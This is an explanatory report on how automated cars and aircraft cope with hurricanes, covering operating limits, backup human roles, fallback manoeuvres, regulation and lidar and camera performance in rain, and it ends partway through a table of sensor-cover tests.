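# Self-driving cars and automated aircraft in hurricanes and other extreme weather, and the people who back them up

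## Operating limits, backup roles and what a hurricane does

In a self-driving car, computers can do all the driving, including steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road. Engineers call the hardware and software that does this an automated driving system (ADS). The best-known self-driving cars are robotaxis, such as the driverless taxis that Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs in several American cities. Aircraft have had automation for much longer, ranging from airliner autopilots to drones that fly a whole route while a pilot watches from the ground.

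Companies and regulators set the conditions in which a self-driving car or automated aircraft may operate, and they often rely on a driver or pilot on board, or on remote staff, to step in when those conditions change. A hurricane can put a vehicle outside several of its limits within an hour, and it can also bring down the phone network that remote staff need in order to help.

### The operational design domain

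A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions it was designed for. The usual definition comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard vocabulary known as J3016. Its publisher, SAE International, is an association of engineers that writes standards for the car and aircraft industries. A domain can include types of road, speeds, places, times of day, weather, and even the presence of lane markings. Each driving feature has only one domain, which combines all of its conditions. If any condition fails, the car is outside the domain and the feature no longer works as designed.

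Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) for its California service is about as broad as any document of its kind. It allows driving on freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks within a mapped area, at all speed limits and all hours. It includes "all rain, fog, and other conditions" and excludes driverless operation only where snow or ice has built up widely on the road. Read literally, this covers the rain of a hurricane, and the document gives no wind speed or water depth at which driving must stop. The cars tend to slow down as fog thickens or rain gets heavier. Waymo also reserves the right to set tighter limits on any given day, and does so when it pauses service for a storm.

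Other companies had much narrower limits. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' list *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025), the delivery company Nuro had permission to operate in light rain and light to moderate fog, at 25 to 35 miles per hour for its commercial service. Mercedes-Benz had a motorway system for daytime use at up to 40 miles per hour, and its entry excluded flooded highways, heavy fog, heavy smoke, heavy dust and snowstorms. No other entry mentioned flooding, and none gave a wind limit. Vehicles with narrow weather limits lose a lot of working time. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that weather limited the American company Aurora's driverless trucks roughly 40% of the time in Texas in 2025, before the company extended their operation to rain, fog and heavy wind.

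The manufacturer defines the domain in its permit application, and the California DMV issues the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Under updated rules, the DMV can later tighten the limits by restricting the weather in which a company's fleet operates, as the trucking magazine CCJ reported in *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.7* also lets emergency officials send a message designating an "avoidance area", which the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or stay out of. Officials could use this power to keep cars away from a flooding river.

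An ODD exit occurs when conditions stop meeting the domain, and it can happen without the system detecting it. SAE International allows some tolerance at the boundary. For example, a system that needs visible lane lines may continue through a short stretch without them, using its map or the vehicle ahead as a guide. The system determines when the change has lasted long enough to require a response.

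### Permission, physical limits and training

An ODD describes what a vehicle is permitted to do more than what it is able to do, and that permission can change within a day. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep, and drove on at reduced speed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, records that Waymo narrowed the "approved scope of operation" for its fleet the same day, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems. The changes made the cars less likely to encounter floodwater but no better at handling it. SAE International notes that manufacturers may also set limits for commercial reasons, such as revenue or risk management. An ODD therefore does not prove that a vehicle would cope with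 the conditions it allows or fail in those it excludes.

A machine's physical limits are much harder to change. According to the National Weather Service's *Turn Around Don't Drown*, 12 inches of moving water can carry away a small car, and 18 to 24 inches can carry away larger vehicles, including trucks and vans. Better software can keep a car out of such water but cannot hold it on the road once it is in. Aircraft are limited by their structural strength and their speed. A small drone flying at its top airspeed of 40 knots into a 64-knot headwind will move backwards over the ground at 24 knots.

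Training limits a self-driving car in ways its permit doesn't show. The models that recognise objects and predict traffic learn from recorded examples and are most reliable on scenes that resemble them. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the conditions of use a distribution shift. A street with two feet of brown water over the kerbs and a wheelie bin floating down the middle is a large shift for a model that learned mostly from dry roads. The model may misread the scene even if the car is permitted to be there and the water is shallow enough to drive through. California's public list of permits doesn't show how much heavy rain or standing water any company's models have learned from.

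### Who is the fallback

J3016 is best known for its levels of automation, from 0 to 5. SAE International describes the levels as names, not a ranking, though people often use them to rank how advanced cars are. In bad weather, the levels matter because they establish who has to act when the system cannot continue. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, as opposed to choosing a destination. The fallback is the response when the system has a serious failure or leaves its domain. Either a person takes over, or somebody or something brings the vehicle to a safer state.

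At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver is the fallback and has to watch the road throughout and correct mistakes without waiting for a warning.

At Level 3, the system does the whole dynamic driving task within its domain, and the person in the seat may look away from the road. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a request to intervene, then keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. The takeover time is the interval between that request and the moment the person has control.

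A Level 4 system handles its own fallback, so nobody on board has to respond or even be awake. When a trip cannot or should not continue, the system has to bring the vehicle to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. It gets there through a minimal risk manoeuvre, which can mean leaving the traffic lanes and parking, or stopping in its current lane. The definition of a minimal risk condition covers the risk of a crash but does not mention water rising around a parked car.

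Even a Level 5 system, which has no domain limits, is not expected to drive in all weather. SAE International measures it against a typically skilled human driver and lists flooded roads, white-out snowstorms and glare ice as conditions that such a driver might not manage either. In those conditions, the vehicle would pull over and wait.

All of these roles describe how a system is meant to be used. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International says that no complete set of tests could verify it. Under the definitions, a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the fallback. Experiments and accident records are needed to show whether a real person can do the job at short notice in a storm.

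### Remote assistants, remote drivers and remote pilots

A robotaxi usually has nobody in the driver's seat, so any human help comes over a data link. That help can take two quite different forms, which news reports often treat as one.

In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps doing all the driving and a distant person supplies information or advice. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for an object in its lane. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the system it can proceed. An assistant may also draw a path around roadworks for the car to follow by itself. In remote driving, the distant person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a trade magazine, described a driverless vehicle that needs help to pass an obstruction. The vehicle counts as Level 3 if someone in the operations centre steers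 it past with a joystick, because a human is performing the fallback, but as Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

Remote driving depends more on the connection than remote assistance does. Latency is the delay before an event at the vehicle appears on the remote person's screen, or before a command reaches the vehicle. A remote driver has to steer continuously despite this delay. An assistant can tolerate more of it because the car keeps monitoring for pedestrians while it waits for a response. If the connection fails completely, which is called lost link, a remotely driven car has no driver. An assisted car still has its own driving system but cannot get help from the assistant. The California DMV requires companies to describe both the average and the maximum latency between their driverless cars and their remote assistants.

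A remote pilot commands an aircraft from the ground or from another aircraft. Some pilots fly by hand with a stick, while others set a route and altitudes and leave the rest to the flight computer. Unlike a car, an aeroplane cannot stop mid-journey, so it has no equivalent of the minimal risk condition until it is on the ground. A drone that loses its link to the pilot therefore has to follow instructions loaded before the flight.

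Airliners have pilots on board, who set targets for the autopilot, such as a heading, an altitude, a speed or a stored route. The autopilot compares these targets with the instrument readings and moves the control surfaces to correct any difference. Many airliners can also land automatically, within set wind limits and at suitably equipped runways. The crew still have to read the weather radar, decide whether to go around a storm and choose another airport if needed. If conditions or faulty readings take the autopilot past its limits, it may disconnect, and the crew then have to fly by hand. The closest equivalent in cars is a Level 2 system.

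### A hurricane, hazard by hazard

A tropical cyclone in the Atlantic becomes a hurricane when its sustained wind reaches 64 knots (74 miles per hour). The Farmers' Almanac's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Scale* defines sustained wind as a one-minute average at 33 feet above the ground. The National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* divides hurricanes into five categories, with Category 3 starting at 96 knots and Category 5 at 137. Gusts are shorter peaks above the sustained wind, and they matter a great deal to a tall van or a light aircraft, which has to correct for each one.

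A hurricane's category describes only its wind. Storm surge is seawater that the wind piles up against the land, and it can travel several miles inland. Surge can reach well over 20 feet and span hundreds of miles of coast, according to the National Weather Service. But Hurricane Charley, which struck Florida in 2004 as a Category 4 storm, produced a peak surge of only about 7 feet, according to the National Hurricane Center. An operator who planned around the category alone could badly misjudge the surge.

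Rain reaches places that the surge does not. The National Hurricane Center reports that tropical cyclones often drop more than 6 inches of rain over a wide area. The rate of rainfall matters more to cameras and laser sensors than the total. Six inches averages about 6 millimetres an hour over a day, but about 50 over three hours. The total and the drainage determine how deep the water gets on the road, and a flash flood can cover a street that was only wet a short time before.

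Freshwater flooding has become the leading cause of direct deaths in American hurricanes. Brennan, Brown and Pope, in *New data from the past ten years reveal increased prominence of freshwater floods*, attributed 57% of direct deaths between 2013 and 2022 to flooding from rain and 11% to storm surge. For the fifty years before that, the shares were 27% and 49%. A few storms can change these shares considerably. Hurricane Harvey alone caused 65 of the freshwater deaths between 2013 and 2022. *Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities*, which covers 1963 to 2024, attributes 36% of direct deaths to freshwater flooding and 33% to surge. According to the National Weather Service, more than half of all flood deaths are vehicle-related.

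Wind also turns loose signs and roofing material into dangerous projectiles. The National Hurricane Center expects fallen trees to block numerous roads in hurricanes of Category 2 or higher. Wind also brings down power lines, and outages may last a few days after a Category 1 hurricane and weeks or even months after a Category 4. Traffic signals without backup power go dark. Mobile phone masts fail once their batteries and generators run down or a falling tree cuts their cable.

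The table groups these hazards by the part of the system they affect. Its entries are based on how the equipment works, not on measurements taken during storms.

| Hazard | Sensing | Vehicle control | Link to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained wind and gusts | Shakes sensors and aircraft | Pushes vehicles off course | Damages masts and lines |
| Heavy rain | Blurs cameras, scatters laser light | Reduces tyre grip | Can weaken satellite signals |
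| Flash flood and storm surge | Hides lane lines and depth | Stalls or floats cars | Floods ground equipment |
| Debris | Presents unfamiliar objects | Blocks the way, damages vehicles | Cuts overhead cables |
| Dark traffic signals | Remove a cue for right of way | Little direct effect | Can prompt more calls for help |
| Lost mobile network | May stop live map updates | Stops remote driving | Cuts the link |
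| Evacuation traffic | Blocks the view | Leaves little room to pull over | Can crowd the network |

Much of the danger comes before or after the hours of high wind. *Understanding Hurricane Forecasts & Impacts*, from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, warns of hazardous conditions well before a hurricane arrives and well after it passes. Evacuation traffic builds while the roads may still be dry. Brennan and colleagues counted nearly as many indirect deaths, which a storm leads to without its forces directly causing them, as direct ones. Traffic accidents made up 16% of the indirect deaths, accidents during preparation and clean-up 15%, and evacuation another 5%. Three quarters of the indirect deaths followed major hurricanes, Category 3 or above, which often cause long and widespread power cuts. A robotaxi kept in a garage during landfall could return to the streets in clear weather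 and still encounter fallen trees blocking the road, traffic lights that are out and no phone signal for contacting help.

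## Engineering analysis: leaving the permitted conditions in mid-trip

A robotaxi can pick up a passenger in light rain and be in a downpour ten minutes later. Engineers can work out much of what has to happen next from simple timing calculations, before testing a car in a storm. This analysis can show that a plan won't work, but not how often a real car would fail.

### Forecast, detection and decision

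An orderly ODD exit begins with a forecast that conditions will soon pass a limit. The car then detects the change, decides what to do, carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, waits somewhere tolerably safe and eventually resumes driving. A delay at one step leaves less time for the rest.

A car's own sensors cover at most a few hundred metres of road, while a weather radar can show a rain band tens of miles away. CEDR, the association of Europe's national road authorities, applies a framework in which outside sensors and data give the driving system information about conditions it cannot measure itself. Earlier warning leaves more options. With an hour's warning, the operator can keep the car in its depot. With ten minutes, the car can take another route or drop its passenger at a suitable place, and with ten seconds it can do little more than brake or ask for help. According to DGITM (2022),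 the French government's transport infrastructure directorate, French traffic law requires the system to ask the driver to take over both when its conditions of use are no longer met and when it predicts that they will probably stop being met.

A limit is of little use if the car cannot tell when it has been reached, and rain is hard to measure. An early US Department of Transportation study of ODDs noted that raindrop sizes vary greatly and that the boundaries of such conditions are hard to define. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens if a car fails to monitor one of its limits. The car keeps driving outside its domain, perhaps normally, but may be unable to stop safely if something breaks. Near the boundary, it could cross back and forth many times without detecting it. Control engineers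 often use two thresholds to keep a system from repeatedly switching back and forth. For example, a car might stop when rain reaches 10 millimetres an hour and resume only after the rate has stayed below 5 millimetres an hour for 15 minutes.

A self-driving car can detect a hazard and still make a bad decision. In the San Antonio flood of April 2026, the Waymo car detected the water and drove on. *Safety implications of transitioning through operational design domains*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, proposes thresholds for a car's remaining braking capacity and its "time to safety" to determine whether it may continue or must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. Neither quantity directly measures the depth of the water ahead, but both tend to get worse in a storm, because tyres grip less and a flooded verge puts the nearest safe stopping place further away.

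### The manoeuvre has to finish first

To pull over, the system must still find the edge of the road, check for traffic behind and brake, and its makers designed it to do all this within its permitted conditions. If the car starts to pull over within those conditions but finishes outside them, it has to complete the manoeuvre in conditions where the makers have not shown that it can. The system therefore needs enough time before the limit to detect the problem, wait for a human if necessary and finish pulling over.

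UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems for motorways, at up to 60 km/h in the original 2020 version and up to 130 km/h after a later amendment. When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a request to intervene. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must start a minimal risk manoeuvre, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand unless there is a severe fault. During the manoeuvre, it should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, about half the braking of an emergency stop on a dry road.

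At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres during the ten-second wait and another 160 metres while braking. It takes about 520 metres and 19 seconds to stop, and it may stop in a motorway lane. Driving to an exit two miles away at 60 mph would take two minutes.

Regulation 157 has different timing rules for planned and unplanned events. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand that the driver take over must come early enough for the car to stop beforehand even if the driver never responds. The regulation lists inclement weather as an unplanned event, so the demand comes only when the car detects it. The car is therefore not guaranteed to stop before it meets a sudden storm. Feeding a forecast into the car would make the storm more like a planned event. The regulation does require manufacturers to have a strategy for weather that shortens the range of the sensors,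 such as slowing down or handing control back to the driver.

Brettin and colleagues report that ISO 34503, an international standard for describing ODDs, requires a vehicle to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, or a handover to a person, when it reaches the border of its domain. This raises a similar problem, because if the rain keeps getting heavier, a car that begins the manoeuvre at the border will finish it outside the domain. The manufacturer can allow for this by setting the border well inside the system's real ability, for example by declaring a limit of 10 millimetres an hour for a car that can still pull over safely at 20. The margin has to cover the fastest increase in rain likely during the manoeuvre, and a hurricane's rain bands can bring torrential rain within minutes. A domain that includes all rain, like Waymo's in California, has no rain border to trigger the manoeuvre.

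Weather also differs from most other limits, such as roadworks, because it moves. A car that stops ahead of a rain band will soon be inside it.

### When stopping is unsafe

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examine what happens after the car has stopped. They stress that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available at the time, which may still be unacceptable. Stopping in a motorway lane is usually among the worst options, because other traffic approaches at high speed. The hard shoulder is usually safer, though a change in traffic can make it unsafe too. Their comparison is illustrative and uses no measured crash rates.

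The simplest fallback is to brake in a straight line. In an earlier study, Brettin and other colleagues simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and judged the strategy unsafe under their assumptions. Heavy rain would probably increase the danger, since the driver behind sees less and needs more distance to stop.

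Rising water can make a parked car unsafe even with no traffic around it. Suppose a car parks in 2 inches of water and the level rises by 6 inches an hour. After 100 minutes the water is 12 inches deep, and flowing water that deep can carry away a small car. By then the rain may be too heavy for the system to drive, and the phone network may have failed. Driving another three minutes to higher ground might have been safer, even though the rain was getting worse. To make that choice, the system needs data on the height and drainage of each stopping place and a rough estimate of how long the car may be there.

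On an evacuation route, a stopped car endangers other people too. If there are two outbound lanes, it can block one of them. The hard shoulder may also be in use, as in Florida, which opens some motorway shoulders to evacuation traffic. Kröger and Brettin, whose analysis concerns private cars, note that a shoulder might not have room for several vehicles from a fleet. If a storm surge is due that evening, a passenger in a car that will not continue may be in more danger than one whose car carries on slowly through heavy rain.

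Kröger and Brettin suggest that a domain should exclude places where a minimal risk manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable state, even if the car can drive there. For a hurricane, this would mean closing underpasses, causeways and low coastal roads to automated cars while those roads are still dry. But that could strand people on an island if a causeway is the only way off and they have no other transport.

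### Getting a stopped car moving again

To show how varied recovery can be, Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why a car might make a minimal risk manoeuvre. They sort them into three groups:

- **Problems within the domain:** crashes, hardware and software faults, a lost radio link, local heavy rain, flooding and fog.
- **Reaching or passing the domain's limits:** unreliable sensor data and incorrect road markings, among others.
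- **Events the design did not allow for:** conditions beyond the values used in design, and combinations that nobody imagined.

A hurricane could produce at least eight of the listed causes at once: a lost link, heavy rain, flooding, objects on the road, hidden markings, traffic jams, unreliable sensor data and conditions beyond the design values. The car generally has to stay put until the cause has gone. Kröger and Brettin report that under European Union rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, or an on-board or remote operator, confirm that the cause has gone. Some of these causes can last for days after the rain stops.

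Other rules depend more on people. ISO 23793-1, a standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, always requires human interaction before the car resumes. In Germany, a remote operator has to check the manoeuvre the car proposes and either accept it or suggest another. In Switzerland, if the system can't move the car, only a driver on the spot may move it. The German procedure can't work remotely without a phone signal, and the Swiss one may require somebody to reach the car through floodwater.

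Even with a good connection, the operator relies mainly on the stranded car's own sensors to judge its surroundings. The car can stay where it is, return to traffic or limp to a better place. Kröger and Brettin accept that the choice may be between two unacceptable risks. For example, rejoining a fast motorway could be more dangerous than waiting, even after the rain has stopped.

They also drew up flow charts of yes-or-no questions for five of the causes, in two sessions with no more than eight participants. In most cases the car stopped as intended, but in some it would have kept driving, contrary to its design or the traffic rules. The charts are useful for finding gaps in a plan. However, they include no probabilities, and their examples are technical failures such as a loss of power or data, so they can't be used to estimate how often a car would become stranded in a flood.

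### A separate operating domain for teleoperation

Having a remote operator take over whenever the automated system reaches its limits can make things worse, as Brettin and colleagues explain. Suppose a remote driver takes a car through rain that its ADS cannot handle, and the link fails halfway. The ADS is outside its permitted conditions, so nobody has defined what the car should do next, and the car is further into the rain than it was when the remote driver took over.

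They propose giving teleoperation (remote driving and remote assistance) its own operating domain. The operator may use teleoperation only where the vehicle can complete a minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection, so the vehicle needs a good link to finish the trip but not to stop safely.

The paper's rain case is set on a motorway with an 80 km/h limit. In dry weather, either the ADS or a remote operator can handle the trip. In rain, only teleoperation can, and the car has an onboard means of stopping safely if the link drops. Neither can handle snow. A regulator could therefore permit the service in summer but not in winter, with the remote operator taking over when it starts to rain. Brettin and colleagues add that if it snowed unexpectedly in summer, the ADS could make a minimal risk manoeuvre as the snow began. This works only if the car finishes the manoeuvre before the snow exceeds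 what it can handle.

The proposal is logically sound but would be expensive to implement. To pull over in heavy rain without help, the car has to perceive the road and choose a safe place to stop, which Brettin and colleagues concede takes what is in effect a Level 4 system. Remote driving was appealing largely because it might avoid the need for one. Stopping is a narrower task than completing a trip, which may make the system easier to build, but they neither built nor tested it. The proposal also departs from ISO 23793-1, which treats the manoeuvre as a function of the ADS rather than of a separate system. One of the paper's four authors works for Vay, a remote-driving company, though the paper's conclusion would restrict what such companies can do.

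Any realistic version of this domain excludes floods. Brettin and colleagues leave one possible exception for further study, which is sending remotely driven vehicles to rescue people in natural disasters when leaving those people there may be more dangerous than losing the link to the vehicle.

### Why one storm's driving proves little

Companies often support their safety claims with the number of miles their cars have driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, set out the limits of this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

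The result follows from what statisticians call the rule of three. Suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability of failure, p, and that the trials are independent. The probability of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

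n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. The true rate could be much lower, but 1,000 trials are too few to establish that.

Suppose that 500 robotaxis operate through a ten-hour storm without a failure, logging 5,000 hours. If those hours were independent trials, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3/5,000 failures per hour, or about one failure in 1,700 hours. They are far from independent, because the cars share one storm and probably the same software, maps and phone network. If the rain stayed just below the rate that would blind their sensors, all 500 got through for the same reason, and a slightly wetter storm could stop them all.

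The most cautious approach is to count the whole storm as one trial. The approximation doesn't work for such a small n, but the exact formula, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance of failure in the next storm. Ten clean storms would lower the bound to 26%, and it would take 59 to get it below 5%. A city that had a comparable storm every five years would need almost three centuries to have that many.

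The evidence is equivalent to somewhere between one and 5,000 independent trials, because cars on different streets encounter different depths of water and different debris. Survey statisticians roughly correct for this kind of clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.1, the 5,000 hours count as about 10 independent ones. If it is 0.01, they count as about 98. Data from a single storm can't settle which value is right, because estimating ρ requires a comparison between storms.

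The total also doesn't show how much of the driving was difficult. If the cars spent only 2% of their time in standing water, they gained 100 hours of relevant experience, and the bound for those conditions is 3% per hour before any correction for clustering. A major software change weakens the evidence further, because the old hours were driven by a different system. A failure is much more informative than a clean hour, since it shows that a problem is possible and may reveal its cause.

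### What the rules require

ISO 34503 covers how a manufacturer describes an automated vehicle's operating limits. According to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, it contains a hierarchy of operating conditions and a format for defining an operational design domain (ODD), mainly for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It classes weather as an environmental condition, separate from scenery and from moving elements such as traffic. The standard makes weather limits easier to compare, but the manufacturer still has to choose the values.

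A new UN regulation will cover automated driving much more broadly than Regulation 157, but it is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved it in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it will bind the countries that apply it, which are expected to include EU members and Japan. A parallel text serves as a non-binding template for countries such as the United States and China.

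Under Regulation 185, a manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does so mainly through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which an authority reviews. The meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe less reliance on fixed pass-fail tests and more on safety management and monitoring after launch. This approach is reasonable for rare storms because no company could drive enough miles in them beforehand. But it depends on reviewers noticing what the manufacturer left out, such as a flood that coincides with a phone outage.

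The UN documents call the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition". According to a proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the driving requirements set out when a car must reach this condition but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the proposal, the car is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on. In April 2026, SAE International proposed that the guidance make clear that a car leaving its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). China's mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, is more specific about the manoeuvre. It requires a Level 3 car to be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver fails to take over, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

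Some of the questions that matter most in a hurricane are still open. In a September paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain asked how to define a mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk and what obligations apply after the car has stopped. In October, Britain also suggested possible new requirements for how an automated car should perform when the remote support it expects is unavailable.

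## Laboratory and track tests of sensors in rain, fog, spray and standing water

Waymo's cars detect the road and other traffic with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Waymo's *Rain Testing in the Sunshine State* announced several weeks of heavy-rain tests in Naples, Florida, during the 2019 hurricane season, but gave no results. Pao, Li and colleagues note in *A Multivariable Model for Predicting Automotive LiDAR Visibility Under Driving-In-Rain Conditions* (2026) that companies have released few measurements of this kind. Much of the public evidence comes from university laboratories.

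### What each sensor loses

Cameras lose contrast. Droplets scatter some of the light from a distant object away from the camera and scatter daylight from elsewhere into it. *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving scenes, models the effect on each pixel as:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance and β rises with the density of the fog. As t falls, everything fades towards the same grey. *Influences of weather phenomena on automotive laser radar systems* (Rasshofer, Spies and Spies, 2011) sets the equivalent of β to 3 divided by the visibility. By that formula, when visibility is 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast.

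Rain also leaves drops on the lens or windscreen, and each drop bends light like a small lens. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which rain made images less clear and changed the edges and brightness of the objects in them.

Lidar light has to cross the fog twice, so an object at 50 metres returns only about 5% of the light that it would in clear air. Water absorbs a little of the light and scatters much more. A drop close to the sensor can also reflect enough light to register as an object. Rasshofer and colleagues put the main risk of such false detections within 10 metres of most sensors. In heavy snow, one scanner produced up to 2.5 false detections per second per square metre in the area just ahead of it. Software can filter these out only by waiting longer or ignoring weak signals, neither of which is acceptable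 in an emergency braking system.

*Predicting the Influence of Rain on LIDAR in ADAS* (Goodin, Carruth and colleagues, 2019) cites studies that found false returns from rain very unlikely with modern car lidars. Spray is a different problem because a lorry's tyres throw up dense clouds of small drops close to the road, where the car's sensors have to detect other vehicles.

Car radar uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long. Fog droplets are at least a hundred times smaller, so fog barely weakens the signal. Raindrops can be close to the wavelength in size, and *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of sensors for railway crossings, identifies rain as the weather that affects radar most. Rain weakens the radar signal and reflects part of it back as clutter, which can hide a faint target. Lidar, by contrast, lost much more signal in fog than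 in rain when *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) modelled both over 200 metres. Radar still works better in rain than cameras and lidar do, but it cannot detect painted lane lines.

### Lidar range and stopping distance

A lidar detects an object only if enough light comes back. Goodin and colleagues calculate the received power as:

P = (ρ / z²) × e^(−2αz)

P is the power relative to a constant for the sensor, ρ describes how much light the target reflects, and z is its distance in metres. The extinction coefficient, α, measures how quickly rain removes light from the beam, per metre. Even in clear air, doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter. The exponential adds the effect of rain, with a 2 because the light makes a round trip. Fitting the equation to measurements from a widely used lidar gave:

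α = 0.01 × R^0.6

where R is the rain rate in millimetres per hour.

Suppose that a lidar can just detect a dark object 100 metres away in clear air. In rain, the object has to be close enough to return the same power. Setting the two powers equal and taking the square root gives:

z = 100 × e^(−αz)

In moderate rain of 10 millimetres an hour, α is about 0.04 and the range falls to 30 metres. In a hurricane's rain band, assumed to drop 50 millimetres an hour (six inches in three hours), the range is 17 metres.

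A car travelling at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) needs about 50 metres to stop on a wet road. It covers 9 metres during a half-second delay before braking. Its braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 metres per second squared, which gives 41 metres when μ is 0.4. To stop within its lidar range, the car would have to slow to about 30 mph in the moderate rain and 22 mph in the rain band.

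These results depend heavily on α, and other physics gives a much lower value. Rasshofer and colleagues include a standard formula for the number of raindrops of each size in a cubic metre of air. A raindrop removes light from about twice its own cross-section, partly by blocking it and partly by diffraction. Adding up all the drops gives:

α ≈ 0.025 / Λ³, where Λ = 4.1 × R^(−0.21)

This is about 1/25 of the fitted coefficient. The sum printed by Rasshofer and colleagues has a smaller constant, which would reduce the result to about 1/50 of the fitted coefficient.

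| Rain rate | Lidar range, coefficient from Goodin and colleagues | Lidar range, coefficient from drop sizes | Stopping distance at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm/h | 30 m | 87 m | 50 m |
| 50 mm/h | 17 m | 73 m | 50 m |
| 100 mm/h | 13 m | 65 m | 50 m |

So, depending on the coefficient, a car doing 40 mph through the rain band either cannot stop in time or has more than 20 metres to spare. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) supports the lower coefficient, calculated from drop sizes, reporting that a similar formula came within 25% of measured extinction. But Goodin and colleagues' simulated ranges resembled those that Rasshofer and colleagues had measured with real sensors under an indoor sprinkler. The most likely explanation is that the higher, fitted coefficient includes losses that don't happen in the air, such as those from water on the sensor's window and from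 wet targets that reflect less light. If so, the lower coefficient is right for the air, but the higher one may better predict how a wet sensor performs.

In standing water, even the longer sensor ranges could be too short for a car to stop in time. If the tyres began to lose contact with the road and the coefficient of friction fell to 0.2, stopping from 40 mph would take about 90 metres.

A lidar's range is only one of the factors that determine how soon a car detects an obstacle. Goodin and colleagues simulated a car with a roof-mounted lidar approaching a concrete barrier 1 metre high. In clear weather, the software detected the barrier only at roughly 20 metres, for reasons such as the spacing of the laser beams. Rain made no difference until it reached 17 millimetres an hour, and at 45 it shortened the detection distance by only 6 metres. They concluded that rain reduced the safe speed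 for this simple system only from about 14 to 12 metres per second.

### Water on the sensor

At Ontario Tech University in Canada, Pao and colleagues measured how water on a lidar's cover affects what the sensor detects. They put a lidar in a small wind tunnel, behind covers made from more than 35 materials, and blew rain at it for two minutes at a time. The target was a mesh wall only 3.3 metres away. Over that distance, even 250 millimetres of rain an hour would remove less than 8% of the light, according to the drop-size calculation, so any larger loss came mostly from water on the cover. They reported the number of laser points the sensor detected in the rain as a share of the number it detected when dry.

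Driving faster greatly increases the rain that hits a forward-facing sensor. In natural rain of 25 millimetres an hour, the sensor's cover received the equivalent of 35 millimetres an hour at 50 km/h and 241 millimetres an hour at 100 km/h.

The cover material mattered about as much as the rain. Engineers describe how a surface sheds water by its contact angle, the angle at which the edge of a drop meets the surface. Water spreads into a film at low angles and forms beads at high ones. In a set of check measurements, the lidar kept these shares of its points:

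| Contact angle of cover | Rain striking the cover | Points kept |
|---|---|---|
| 144° (extremely water-repellent) | 5 mm/h | 90% |
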